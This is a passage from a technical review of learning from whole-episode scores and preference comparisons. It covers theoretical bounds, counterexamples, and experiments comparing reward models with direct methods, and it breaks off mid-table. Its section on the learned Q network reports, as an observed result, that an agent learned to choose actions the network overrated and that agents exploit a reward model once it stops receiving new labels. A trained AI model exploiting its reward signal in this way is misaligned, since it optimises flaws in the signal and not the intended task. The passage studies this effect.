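Work on learning from a single score per episode, called outcome supervision, predates these results. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor studied it in 2021, as did Chatterji and colleagues. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) lists both among the results that rely on a well-structured reward, usually a linear one. In process supervision, the learner gets a score for every step. This sounds much easier, so people have put a good deal of effort into collecting step-by-step labels.

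The usual argument that learning from totals takes more data than learning from individual steps concerns coverage, or how well the data represents the behaviour that a new policy would produce. Suppose the data comes from a policy that picks heads or tails at random at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always picks heads. If the state doesn't record earlier choices, each state-action pair is at most twice as common under the new policy as in the data, but the full run of 20 heads is about a million times as common. If learning from totals required coverage of whole trajectories, it would be impractical in long tasks.

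Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that coverage of single steps is enough. Their method fits a reward function to the totals by least squares, uses it to fill in the missing step rewards, and passes the result to any standard offline algorithm. With $n$ trajectories and a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate rewards that includes the true one, the error in the predicted return of a policy is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most a constant times

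$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

$C$ is the largest ratio between how often the policy and the data visit any state-action pair, which is 2 in the coin example.

This is surprising because errors on single steps can cancel in a run's total reward. Suppose the fitted reward is too high by 1 before some state and too low by 1 after it. A run through that state could then have the right total despite both errors. But different runs enter and leave the state by different routes. For all their totals to be right, every common route in must carry the same error, and every common route out must carry the opposite one. An error with that pattern is potential shaping, which doesn't change which policy is optimal.

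The theorem still requires coverage. In the earlier example, where the data showed only that the key and the door were worth 5 together, the agent never walked past the door with the key. $C$ is infinite for a policy that does this, so the theorem gives no guarantee for that policy. "No harder up to polynomial factors" also allows a large difference in difficulty. At 100 steps, the factor $H^3$ in the number of trajectories is a million, and Jia and colleagues leave open how much of that factor is necessary.

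They then extend the analysis to Bradley-Terry comparisons of trajectories with returns between 0 and $V$. For a fitted reward model, the resulting policy falls short of the best by at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\, V e^{2V} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(N/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ now counts comparisons, $N$ is the number of candidate models, and $C$ has to cover both the learned policy and the best one. For DPO they prove a bound of the same form. (They write both with the number of policies, although the first method chooses among reward functions, so presumably the number of those belongs there.) DPO needs some extra conditions. The environment must be deterministic, the policy class must include the best policy under the KL penalty, and the log-ratios to the reference policy must stay bounded. Its shortfall is also measured with that penalty included.

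This is the closest the theory comes to comparing the two routes directly, and it gives neither an advantage. The better coverage condition helps both only when different histories can lead to the same state. In text generation, the state usually contains everything written so far, so covering the last step means covering the whole trajectory.

A learner that can restart from any step can also label a step by trying an action, continuing with some fixed policy $\mu$, and using the outcomes. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage under any such $\mu$ works as a step reward, because a policy's total advantage differs from its return only by a constant. The expected reward-to-go, $Q$, can fail as a step reward because rewarding the agent with $Q$ at every step counts the same future reward repeatedly. They construct a task in which the best policy for $Q$ falls short by at least a third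 of the maximum return.

### Exploring with only the totals

An agent that gathers its own data can't take coverage for granted. Chen and colleagues replace it with coverability, $C_{\text{cov}}$, which measures how well the best possible dataset could cover everything that any policy might visit. In a small table it never exceeds the number of state-action pairs. Their algorithm chooses a reward function and a value function together, favouring pairs that fit the data and promise a high return, and then tries the policy they recommend. With totals only, and function classes of dimension $d$, it needs about

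$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\, d\, H^3}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes. A comparable algorithm with per-step rewards has a bound smaller by about a factor of $H$. The version for preferences compares each exploratory run with one from a fixed reference policy. Its bound has the same form, with an extra factor that depends on $\beta$, the scale of the judge's noise. Returns here lie between 0 and 1, so that factor conceals the exponential cost that Jia and colleagues write out.

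Choosing the reward and the value function together turns out to matter. Chen and colleagues give a task with two steps where only the second choice counts, and two candidate rewards:

| | First step | Second step, action 1 | Second step, action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Alternative | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Both rewards give a total of 0.39 to a run that ends with action 2. If the learner settles on the alternative reward, it will keep choosing action 2 and never collect the run that would expose the mistake, however long it trains. The joint method avoids this because a total of 0.40 is available under the true reward, and an optimistic learner will try for it. The counterexample relies on ties always being broken the wrong way, but it still proves that fitting a reward first and exploring afterwards can fail, even when the true reward is among the candidates.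 It is not evidence against reward models in general, since the joint method uses one too.

In some environments, totals are exponentially worse than step rewards. The example of Chen and colleagues again has two steps. The agent first picks a direction $a$ from a very large set of directions in $d$ dimensions, and this becomes the next state. The reward depends on a hidden direction $v$:

$$r_1 = \tfrac13\big[\max(0,\, a \cdot v - b) + a \cdot v + 1\big], \qquad r_2 = \tfrac13\big[1 - a \cdot v\big]$$

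An agent that sees $r_2$ learns how closely its choice agrees with $v$, and it can find $v$ by something like linear regression in about $d^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes. In the total, the two $a \cdot v$ terms cancel:

$$r_1 + r_2 = \tfrac23 + \tfrac13 \max(0,\, a \cdot v - b)$$

With $b$ set suitably, this is exactly 2/3 for every direction in the set except $v$. The agent can only try directions until it finds $v$. The number of directions grows exponentially with $d$, and the paper's construction allows over 600 million at $d = 100$.

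Comparisons don't help either. Any two runs that miss $v$ have equal returns, so a Bradley-Terry judge picks each with probability 1/2. Reward models and direct methods are equally affected, since the difficulty lies in the feedback. The example doesn't contradict the upper bound, because every direction leads to its own state, which makes $C_{\text{cov}}$ very large. Such environments are hard because they combine informative step rewards that cancel in the total with too many distinct states to try. Few practical tasks are likely to have step rewards that cancel so exactly.

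Cutting runs into segments can remove both kinds of difficulty. In the hidden-direction task, judging the two steps separately would reveal $v$. Shorter segments also reduce the largest difference in reward that the judge has to express. If a return of 6 is spread evenly over six segments, $1/\alpha^2$ falls from 164,000 to 26. In the three rooms it falls only to about 23,000, because the door alone accounts for 5 of the 6. More segments also mean more labels per run, and a judge who only adds up the rewards inside a segment will still have no preference for picking up the key.

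### Guarantees without a reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang, Wei and Ying, 2024) presents BSAD, an algorithm that finds the best policy by working backwards from the last decision. It takes one action in $M$ runs and a different action in another $M$, and the judge says which batch has the higher average return. Once the algorithm has found, for each state, an action that reliably beats the others, it moves one step earlier and repeats the procedure, using the choices it has already made for the later steps.

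In the three rooms, BSAD would learn what to do at the door first, then with the apple, and then with the key. By the time it reaches the key, the agent has already learned to open the door, so the runs with the key earn 5 more and the judge's preference credits the right action. Learning in backward order therefore assigns credit as a critic would, without an explicit step reward.

Large enough batches solve the problem of the gamble that usually wins but occasionally loses 20, much as ten repetitions within one run did. The result that an error-free judge can't identify the best policy doesn't apply to batches, because it concerns comparisons of single runs.

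BSAD finds the best policy with high probability within about

$$\frac{S A^3 H^3 M \log(1/\delta)}{(\bar\Delta\, p)^2}$$

episodes. $\bar\Delta$ is the smallest margin above one half with which the best action's batch wins, and $p$ is the chance of reaching the least accessible state when the agent tries its best to get there. The algorithm makes at most one query for every $2M$ episodes, which looks very economical. But each query requires the judge to average the returns of $2M$ runs without error, so a person would have far more to watch than the number of queries suggests.

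BSAD works only for small tables of states and actions. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, give a method for any policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$, such as a neural network. Each update has four stages:

1. Perturb the policy. Draw a random direction $v$ of length 1 in the space of parameters, and form a second policy with parameters $\theta + \mu v$, where $\mu$ is a small distance.
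2. Compare trajectories. Run both policies to produce $N$ pairs, and ask $M$ judges about each pair.
3. Infer the difference in value. Turn the share $p_n$ of judges who prefer the perturbed policy's run into a difference in return, and average over the pairs.
4. Update the policy. Move $\theta$ along $v$ if the perturbed policy did better, and the opposite way if it did worse.

With $d$ parameters and $\sigma$ for the preference curve, the estimated gradient is

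$$\hat g = \frac{d}{\mu} \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sigma^{-1}(p_n) \right) v$$

If the perturbed policy earns 0.2 more on average and $\mu$ is 0.1, the return rises at a rate of about 2 along $v$. The factor $d$ makes up for testing only one direction out of $d$. Shares close to 0 or 1 would give huge differences, so the method trims them first. The perturbation can't be too small, because a finite panel of judges leaves some bias in the inferred difference, and dividing by a small $\mu$ magnifies that bias.

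The method assigns no credit to actions at all. If a perturbation makes the agent take the key more often and also miss the apple more often, both changes share the verdict, and only further random directions can separate them. The bound shows how expensive this could be:

$$\frac{d^8 H^3}{\epsilon^5} \log\frac{d}{\epsilon}$$

comparisons. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies it by more than 256. A plain table for 25 states and four actions has 100 parameters, so $d^8$ is already $10^{16}$. The true requirement may be far lower.

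The guarantee is also weaker than the others. Here $\epsilon$ limits the expected squared length of the gradient, so the method finds a policy that small changes can hardly improve. An agent that never takes the key and never tries the door has such a policy, because doing only one of these does not help. However, the method works in environments with random outcomes, where the derivation of DPO does not hold, and with preference curves other than the logistic.

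Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm for deterministic environments that has no separate reward model. Like IPL, it derives the reward from the value function. It needs to represent only the value function correctly, but its guarantee covers feedback given as numerical totals, not comparisons.

### Setting the rates side by side

All the rates below leave out constants and logarithms, apart from the logarithm of the number of models.

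| Result | Reward model? | Feedback | Quantity and rate | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, P2R in a small table | Yes | Pairs of single steps | Episodes: $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$; comparisons: $H^2S^2A^2/(\alpha^2\epsilon^2)$ | Within $\epsilon$ of the best return |
| Jia and colleagues, fitted reward | Yes | Fixed set of trajectory pairs | Comparisons: $H^3V^2e^{4V}C\log N/\epsilon^2$ | Within $\epsilon$ of the best return |
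| Jia and colleagues, DPO | Implicit | Fixed set of trajectory pairs | Same form | Within $\epsilon$ of the best return minus KL penalty |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | New trajectory pairs | Comparisons: $C_{\text{cov}}dH^3/\epsilon^2$, times a factor for $\beta$ | Within $\epsilon$ of the best return, scaled to 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, BSAD | No | Error-free judgments of batches | Episodes: $SA^3H^3M/(\bar\Delta p)^2$; comparisons: at most one per $2M$ episodes | The best policy |
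| Zhang and Ying | No | New trajectory pairs, many judges | Comparisons: $d^8H^3/\epsilon^5$ | Expected squared gradient at most $\epsilon$ |

Only the two results of Jia and colleagues can be compared directly. In Zhang and Ying's result, $d$ is the number of policy parameters, while in Chen and colleagues' result it measures the complexity of function classes. The significance of an error also depends on the scale of returns, since 0.1 is a tenth of the maximum return when that maximum is 1 but a hundredth when it is 10. SPO's fast rate doesn't belong in the table because it is measured in rounds with exact win rates.

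Which of two bounds is smaller can depend on the accuracy required, even when both count the same thing. Zhang and colleagues list $H^4SA/\epsilon^2$ episodes for P2R with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, and $H^2S^2A/\epsilon^2 + S^4H^3/\epsilon$ for PEPS, a method without a reward model that Xu and colleagues published in 2020. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, P2R has the smaller bound until $\epsilon$ falls to about 0.02, and PEPS has the smaller bound below that. The bounds omit constants that could easily move that point, and PEPS makes different assumptions about the preferences.

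The lower bounds and counterexamples are firmer, but none of them shows that fitting a reward model takes fewer or more comparisons than learning from the labels directly. An unknown preference curve, or an error-free judge of single runs, can leave the best policy undetermined whether or not the learner fits a reward. The hidden-direction task has a proven exponential gap between totals and step rewards, and this gap affects both routes. The trap with two candidate rewards separates two procedures, but both use a reward model. Proofs that separate reward learning from DPO need a further assumption about whether the reward or the policy is simpler.

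## Experiments in which a known reward produced the labels

The theorems leave open whether fitting a reward model saves labels or environment steps. Experiments can test this by training agents with and without a reward model on comparisons that a program labels using the true reward, then measuring how much of that reward each agent earns. Swamy and colleagues did this for SPO, their win-rate method, and Yu did it for comparisons at each step.

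### Win rates against a reward model

The SPO experiments used simulated robots from DMControl, a standard set of continuous control tasks. A program compared complete trajectories and always labeled the one with the higher true return as preferred. Swamy and colleagues trained two agents with soft actor-critic, a common algorithm that reuses stored experience, and gave them networks of the same size. The SPO agent's reward was each trajectory's win rate against the 100 most recent ones, divided equally over its steps. The other agent's reward came from a model that scored each state and action and was fitted to comparisons of whole trajectories with the Bradley-Terry loss.

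To avoid handicapping the reward model, the researchers kept updating it throughout training on comparisons of the agent's own recent behaviour, and searched extensively for good learning rates and update rules. One difference was that the SPO agent stored only 100,000 steps of experience instead of a million, because a win rate against old opponents goes out of date.

Over ten runs per task, SPO matched the reward model or learned faster. The reward model showed no benefit from credit assignment, even though a true per-step reward had produced every label.

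This result is about the number of environment steps needed when labels are plentiful. SPO used about a million comparisons per run (10,000 trajectories, each compared with 100 others), and the reward model used about 2.5 million. Swamy and colleagues describe their question as whether a reward model helps "when teacher queries are cheap". They did not try to reduce the number of labels for either method, and they left out the techniques that PEBBLE and its predecessors used to get more from each label, such as choosing informative pairs. The judge has already ranked every new trajectory against a hundred others, so a model that can predict the ranking adds little.

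Two further experiments tested whether the design had put the reward model at a disadvantage. Whole trajectories might have been too hard for it to learn from, since earlier work had used short clips. When Swamy and colleagues switched to short clips, the reward model did better in some environments and worse in others. When they stopped updating it partway through training, which is closer to two-stage RLHF, its performance consistently declined. Christiano and colleagues had seen the same problem when they collected labels only at the start. SPO's advantage over a frozen reward model would therefore have been larger.

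In another task, the judge's preferences did not follow a sum of step rewards. The agent had to earn as much as possible while keeping its reward in the last quarter of the run below a limit, $r_{\max}$. An agent that behaves the same way throughout can earn at most about $4\,r_{\max}$, so beating that total requires earning more in the earlier quarters than in the last. SPO consistently beat it, while the agent with the reward model often struggled to. No reward for single steps can express a limit on a quarter's total, so this failure shows what happens when the reward model's main assumption is false and is not evidence about the case where a true reward produced the labels.

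### The same comparisons for every method

Yu gave the reward model and the direct method the same comparisons, and specified the statistical tests, decision rules and expected results before the main runs. The eight trajectories in each group started from the same state, and at each step a program compared every pair by their subsequent rewards. The labels contained no errors.

All methods used the same version of PPO (proximal policy optimization), which limits how far each update can change the policy. The reward model scored states and actions, and the agent that used it also had an ordinary critic. Two direct methods used the per-step comparisons, and one of them also used the critic that ranks states. SPO compared whole trajectories with a queue of 64.

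The tasks were to make a robot run (HalfCheetah), make a robot hop (Hopper), land a spacecraft on a pad (LunarLander), swing a two-link arm upwards (Acrobot) and use a key to reach a goal in a small grid world (DoorKey). The table gives average returns over ten runs, with 95 percent confidence intervals. Accuracy is the share of comparisons whose labels matched the fitted reward model's ranking. For DoorKey, returns are averaged over all of training, because every method eventually solved the task in at least 99 percent of episodes.

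| Task | Reward model | Per-step comparisons | Per-step with critic | SPO | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,371 ± 690 | 1,481 ± 162 | 2,196 ± 523 | 1,310 ± 363 | 0.99 |
| Hopper | 1,827 ± 162 | 1,881 ± 414 | 2,114 ± 171 | 2,564 ± 688 | 1.00 |
| LunarLander | 205 ± 11 | 262 ± 4 | 258 ± 12 | 102 ± 47 | 0.70 |
| Acrobot | −208 ± 110 | −128 ± 94 | −86 ± 3 | −126 ± 94 | 0.80 |
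| DoorKey | 0.812 ± 0.032 | 0.830 ± 0.011 | 0.833 ± 0.020 | 0.649 ± 0.080 | not given |

The reward model was significantly worse than per-step comparisons only on LunarLander. It had the highest mean of these methods on HalfCheetah, but its interval overlaps heavily with that of the critic variant. Its mean was the lowest on Acrobot, but the results varied too much between runs to show whether it was actually worse. Yu had predicted that the reward model would do about as well as direct comparisons on both LunarLander and Acrobot, so Yu had not set out to find the poor LunarLander result.

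SPO's results are harder to reconcile with those of Swamy and colleagues. SPO earned the highest mean reward on Hopper but only half as much as the reward model on LunarLander. Yu's version of SPO ran on PPO instead of soft actor-critic, and the tasks were different, so these results are not a failed replication. But they suggest that the choice of direct method can matter as much as the choice between a direct method and a reward model.

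DoorKey is the closest of these tasks to the three-room example, since the only reward comes at the goal. If reward models were especially good at crediting a key, the advantage should have appeared here. The reward model and the two per-step methods showed no measurable difference in learning speed, while SPO was about 22 percent slower. But the map was only five squares by five. Yu excluded larger maps because even an agent trained on the true reward failed there in some runs, so these results don't cover a long delay between the key and the door.

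### Why the reward model fitted the landing task poorly

An accuracy of 0.70 on LunarLander is surprising, because the program that produced the labels added up rewards. Yu doesn't test the cause, so the explanation that follows is an inference.

One clue comes from a separate analysis of LunarLander episodes. In 76 percent of those that reached the time limit, the lander was already standing motionless on both legs and had not received the landing bonus only because its engines were still firing slightly. Episodes with and without the bonus can therefore contain almost identical states. If a model gives 1 point for each step the lander stands on the pad, with a discount factor of 0.99, a lander that stands there for another 400 steps collects about 98 points, while one that finishes on the next step collects 1. The model therefore ranks the worse run far above the better one. To rank them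 correctly, it has to give a large score to the single step on which the lander settles and almost nothing to hundreds of steps that look nearly the same.

That difficulty can't explain the accuracy of 0.80 on Acrobot, where the agent loses one point per step until the arm is high enough. A reward model that gave −1 to every step would rank finished runs perfectly, and even a tiny network can represent a constant. The model may have had too little training on each batch, since each update made only two passes over recent data. Ties could also have lowered the accuracy, because two runs that both run out of time are equally good, and a fitted model is unlikely to give them exactly equal totals.

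Low accuracy may therefore mean only that this network, trained in this way, hasn't found a per-step reward, even if one exists. The distinction matters little for someone deciding how to train an agent. Yu recommends fitting a reward model, measuring the share of comparisons it ranks correctly, and using the comparisons directly if that share is well below one. Measuring this on comparisons held back from training is sensible, because a large network can memorise the rest.

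The check is easy to run, but only four tasks support it, and passing it doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn well. On HalfCheetah, the reward model matched 99 percent of the comparisons, yet the agent trained on it earned 2,371, while PPO trained on the true reward earned 4,488. A model can rank runs almost perfectly and still divide each run's total reward among its steps in a way that slows learning.

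### Other tests with shared labels

Zhang and Ying compared their perturbation method, ZPG, with a reward model on a grid of 25 squares. About half the squares held a random reward, positive or negative, and each of the agent's 20 moves went in the opposite direction with probability 0.4. A reward model for this task has only 25 numbers to learn. Labels were also plentiful, because 1,000 simulated judges compared each of 1,000 pairs of trajectories for every policy update, a total of one million judgments.

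| Method | Return, Bradley-Terry judges | Return, Weibull judges |
|---|---|---|
| ZPG | 1.94 | 2.13 |
| Reward model with PPO | 1.80 | 1.72 |
| Online DPO | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| DPO on fixed data | −4.13 | −4.25 |

Each figure has an interval of about 0.09 either way, calculated by evaluating the trained policies many times. The intervals don't show how much the results would change if training were repeated, which matters for a lead as small as the 0.14 with Bradley-Terry judges. Zhang and Ying attribute that lead partly to errors in the reward model. DPO on fixed data did far worse than everything else, and they give two likely reasons: its derivation assumes that actions have predictable results, and the method stays close to a poor starting policy.

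The Weibull judges follow a different preference curve, which also depends on the order of presentation. If one trajectory is better by a point, the judge picks it 71 percent of the time in one position and 75 percent in the other. ZPG's lead over the reward model grew to 0.41, but much of the increase may come from better information about the judges, since ZPG used the correct curve to interpret the labels while the reward model still assumed Bradley-Terry. With 100 judges per pair instead of 1,000, ZPG still led, 2.02 to 1.63.

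The direct methods have a more mixed record offline. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on six simulated robot-arm tasks, giving each method the same labels. The methods included P-IQL, which fits a reward model, and CPL, which doesn't. The paper's own method, PPL, is also direct, but it accounts for which policy produced each segment. This matters because a segment can end badly either from poor actions or from a policy that would have wasted a good position.

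The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over the six tasks. Some datasets came from similar policies, and others added behaviour from policies that succeeded only 20 or 50 percent of the time. The labels covered either all pairs of segments or one comparison per segment.

| Dataset | Imitating preferred segments | CPL | P-IQL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar policies, all pairs | 58 | 51 | 63 | 68 |
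| Similar policies, one comparison each | 55 | 51 | 69 | 72 |
| Mixed policies, all pairs | 43 | 34 | 52 | 57 |
| Mixed policies, one comparison each | 44 | 40 | 58 | 66 |

P-IQL, which fits a reward model, beat CPL, which doesn't, in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset. CPL did worse on average than simply imitating the preferred segments. Fitting a reward model was not clearly better overall, however, because PPL, which also does without one, had the highest average on every dataset, though it beat P-IQL in only 14 of the 24 combinations. Part of PPL's success came from using the source of each segment, which P-IQL didn't use. When Cho and colleagues replaced the true source with a guess based on the segment's actions, PPL's performance fell a little on data from similar policies and much more on mixed data.

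These labels also came from estimated regret, which a program calculated with the critic of an agent that always succeeded. The labels therefore already reflected long-run consequences, as in the PAWS experiments. In a smaller online test on five tasks, PPL performed about as well as PEBBLE with less than a tenth of the parameters, but Cho and colleagues note that PPL's results depended heavily on the choice of pairs to compare.

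### How finely to divide the credit

If credit assignment is the main advantage of a reward model, we should first ask how much fine-grained credit helps. Yu tested this by varying whether each action's credit came from the whole run or only from what followed the action, and whether the agent saw comparisons or true returns. None of the four versions used a critic. The versions with true returns used GRPO, which scores each run relative to the others in its group. The results are averages over five runs.

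| Task | Comparisons, whole run | Comparisons, per step | True returns, whole run | True returns, per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 ± 0 | 499 ± 2 | 500 ± 1 | 499 ± 2 |
| Acrobot | −87 ± 2 | −86 ± 1 | −90 ± 3 | −86 ± 2 |
| LunarLander | 151 ± 149 | 262 ± 7 | 228 ± 67 | 242 ± 33 |
| Hopper | 1,627 ± 552 | 1,594 ± 451 | 1,393 ± 343 | 1,287 ± 274 |
| HalfCheetah | −39 ± 64 | 1,094 ± 179 | 2 ± 141 | 1,123 ± 170 |

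On HalfCheetah, the agent learned almost nothing from whole-run credit, even with true returns. Each run lasts 1,000 steps, so a single score for the whole run carries very little information about any one action. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and on Acrobot and Hopper, finer credit made no clear difference. Whether finer credit is needed depends on the task, and where it was needed, plain comparisons could provide it without a reward model.

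Replacing numbers with comparisons did little harm by itself. With ten runs per task, Yu found no significant difference between per-step comparisons and per-step returns on any of four tasks, though the results were close enough to establish equivalence only on LunarLander. The exception is the kind of gamble described earlier, which usually wins but has a lower average reward. In a test that included such a gamble, the agent trained on comparisons chose it in all 20 runs. GRPO also chose it in all 20, even though it received the true rewards, because it rescales them within each group.

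On HalfCheetah, the comparisons probably don't explain the large gap between comparison methods and ordinary PPO. Per-step GRPO used the true returns and reached only 1,622 after three million steps, while PPO with its critic reached 4,488. The reward model's relatively good result may come more from the critic it makes possible than from how it splits the labels. SPO's result fits this explanation. SPO started from whole-run scores, which had failed on HalfCheetah without a critic, but it divided them among the steps, fed them to a critic, and reached 1,310. Yu's first version of SPO mistakenly put the whole score on the last step and failed even on CartPole. Since the error didn't change the total scores, the failure shows how much their division among steps can affect learning.

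Finer labels matter more as trajectories get longer. Assmus and colleagues varied trajectory length on three simulated robots, with 100 training runs for each setting. With longer trajectories, their segment-based method, SP3O, improved on two robots and held steady on HalfCheetah. ZPG, which compares whole trajectories, got worse on all three, and online DPO got worse on two.

### When a model supplies the whole signal

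Besides reducing noise, a critic fitted to comparisons can estimate the value of every possible action. The agent could then use those estimates as its advantages without using the observed comparisons again. This resembles the reward-model approach, because the policy learns from a function fitted to the labels rather than from the labels directly.

Yu tried this with a network $Q(s,a)$ trained on the per-step comparisons. For each state, the method subtracted the average score of eight sampled actions from the score of the action the agent took. On HalfCheetah, this agent learned faster than the others for about 1.2 million steps and then steadily got worse. It finished at 798, compared with 1,481 for per-step comparisons and 2,196 for the version with a critic. On Hopper it reached 522, compared with 1,881 and 2,114.

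The network still ranked about 67 percent of pairs correctly throughout the decline. Ranking those pairs mostly requires distinguishing good situations from bad ones, while the policy depends on small differences between actions in the same situation. The agent learned to choose actions that the network overrated, and those errors barely affected the network's measured accuracy.

Yu then added the observed comparisons back as a correction. Returns stopped declining and rose to 1,766 on HalfCheetah and 2,189 on Hopper, but these were no better than the returns from using the critic that ranks states.

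The reward model on HalfCheetah also supplied the whole signal, but it didn't collapse in this way. One likely reason is that it scored only steps the agent had taken, and the simulator then determined what followed, whereas the $Q$ network also had to score sampled actions that the agent never tried. This explanation is untested, but it agrees with the older finding that agents exploit a reward model once it stops receiving new labels.

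### Wrong labels

Some wrong labels do more damage than others. Suppose the first of two runs is better, so the correct label is +1, and the judge gives the wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon$. The expected label is

$$(1-\varepsilon)(+1) + \varepsilon(-1) = 1 - 2\varepsilon$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.25$ this is 0.5, the halved signal mentioned earlier. Each label is still either +1 or −1, so the agent needs roughly four times as many labels to detect the difference as reliably.

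If the judge instead guesses on the closest half of the pairs and is always right about the rest, the overall error rate is again 25 percent. But the clear comparisons keep their full weight of 1, and the errors affect only pairs whose runs are almost equally good. Favouring whichever run comes first is also harmless on average if the order is random, because it helps and hurts every action equally often.

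Yu tested these cases on LunarLander, with about a quarter of the labels wrong in each:

| Kind of error | Per-step comparisons | Per-step with critic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 262 ± 4 | 258 ± 12 |
| Independent random flips | 70 ± 79 | 259 ± 6 |
| Errors on near-ties | 258 ± 6 | 261 ± 8 |
| Favouring the first run | 250 ± 12 | 263 ± 6 |
| Choosing the first run when unsure | 249 ± 10 | 263 ± 6 |

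Only the independent flips did serious harm, as the calculation predicts, and the critic removed that harm. But it did not prevent harm on every task. On Acrobot, its average score fell from −86 to −142 when the judge favoured the first run, and to −177 when the judge chose the first run only if unsure, because one or two of the ten training runs failed almost completely. Errors that cancel on average still add noise, and a training run that gets stuck early may never recover.

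Unlike Yu, Swamy and colleagues trained the reward model on noisy labels, which they produced by flipping labels independently. SPO kept up with the reward model on some tasks but did noticeably worse on others. Swamy and colleagues concluded that a reward model has limited use when the judge is always right but can provide a strong empirical benefit when the judge makes mistakes.

SPO already averages many labels into each score. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the random error in an average over 100 opponents is about 0.09 on the scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.33 for the seven opponents in Yu's groups. The reward model's advantage on some tasks suggests that it also helps to pool labels across similar trajectories. The critic in the LunarLander test pooled labels too, so pooling doesn't require a reward. Swamy and colleagues suggest fitting a preference model, which predicts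 the winner of each pair, to see whether it would match the reward model on those tasks.

A real judge may make most of its errors on near-ties. Yu asked two of Google's language models to judge written descriptions of LunarLander episodes. The models agreed with the true reward on 64 to 66 percent of pairs when they compared or ranked the descriptions, but on only 55 to 57 percent when they scored each description separately. Their rankings were essentially perfect when exactly one of the two landers had crashed, but little better than guessing on near-ties.

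Such errors should do little damage, but they can still prevent learning when the judge compares only near-ties. Yu used the smaller model to train an agent that also had to finish on the left half of the pad. In the first attempt, the descriptions left out the lander's speed, and every episode of every run ended in a crash. An untrained agent nearly always crashes, so the judge was comparing crashes and couldn't identify which was closer to a landing. With fuller descriptions, 99 percent of the episodes that didn't end in a crash finished on the left. But only 27 percent of episodes ended in a landing, compared with 92 percent when a program supplied correct labels at the same steps. The judge's accuracy on closely matched crashes was still only 53 percent.

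### Ten percent of a very large number

Comparing every pair of runs at every step takes an enormous number of labels. Yu tried two ways to reduce that number. The first put each run in a single random pair at every step, which takes about 15 percent as many labels. The second compared all pairs, but only at every tenth step, and gave the actions in between the same credit. The table shows the percentage of its original performance that each agent kept.

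| Task and method | All pairs, every tenth step (10% of labels) | One pair each, every step (15% of labels) | One pair each, every tenth step (1.5% of labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, per-step | 99 | 81 | 83 |
| HalfCheetah, with critic | 77 | 69 | 64 |
| LunarLander, per-step | 102 | 98 | 98 |
| LunarLander, with critic | 102 | 98 | 100 |

Comparing all pairs at fewer steps worked better on HalfCheetah. A run's future reward changes little within ten steps, so labels at neighbouring steps are largely redundant. Comparing a run with seven opponents shows roughly how good it was, whereas comparing it with one shows only whether it won or lost. The version with a critic lost more on HalfCheetah, perhaps because the critic also had less data to learn from, though Yu did not test this.

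Ten percent of the labels for HalfCheetah is still about a million. Eight runs give 28 pairs at each time point, or 3.5 labels for every step an agent takes, so three million steps produce about 10.5 million labels. At the three to five seconds per comparison that contractors needed in 2017, a million labels would take one person between 800 and 1,400 hours. Ranking all eight runs at once would reduce the work to about 37,500 rankings. By comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots with 700 to 1,400 labels.

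Neither Yu nor Swamy and colleagues tested a reward model with so few labels, which is where it should be most useful. With 1,000 comparisons, SPO with a queue of 100 could score only ten trajectories. A reward model fitted to the same comparisons could score new behaviour for millions of steps, though any errors in the model would affect the scores. The finding that direct methods match reward models online therefore applies only when the judge can keep answering throughout training.

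Fixed datasets allow a comparison of both approaches with few labels, because direct methods such as CPL and IPL can reuse the same labels. In the Meta-World experiments described earlier, methods that fitted a reward model mostly outperformed CPL and IPL when labels were scarce. Programs produced those labels by adding up rewards or advantages exactly and applying the same rule to every pair. People may not do this, and in the PAWS study's small test with human labels, IPL matched the best of the established reward-model methods on the door task.

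## Whether the reward is easier to learn than the policy

When labels are scarce, a reward model has an advantage if the reward is easier to learn than the policy. Most of the debate over whether the reward is easier to learn has been about language models, where researchers compare DPO with two-stage RLHF, which fits a reward model and then optimizes a policy against it.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that the reward is usually easier to learn than the policy. A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reward model only has to score the finished response, while DPO's policy has to choose every token well, so it has to learn how each choice affects the finished response's reward.

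### A simple reward with a complicated value

Write $y_{\le t}$ for a response up to and including token $t$, and leave out the prompt. For a true reward $r^*$ and a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy chooses each token with probability

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})\, \exp\!\big(q^*(y_{\le t})/\beta\big)$$

where the value $q^*$ follows a recursion that starts from the end of the response:

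$$q^*(y_{\le t}) = \begin{cases} r^*(y) & \text{if } y_t \text{ ends the response} \\[4pt] \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid y_{\le t})} \exp\!\big(q^*(y_{\le t}, s)/\beta\big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The last token's value is the reward, and an earlier token's value is an average over the reference policy's possible continuations, weighted towards those with higher reward.

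In this example, each reply has two words, the reward is 2 if the second word is "thanks" and 0 otherwise, and $\beta = 1$. If the reference policy follows "Many" with "thanks" 90 percent of the time, the value of "Many" is $\log(0.9 \times e^2 + 0.1)$, or about 1.91.

| First word | Chance that the reference policy continues with "thanks" | Reward for the first word | Value of the first word |
|---|---|---|---|
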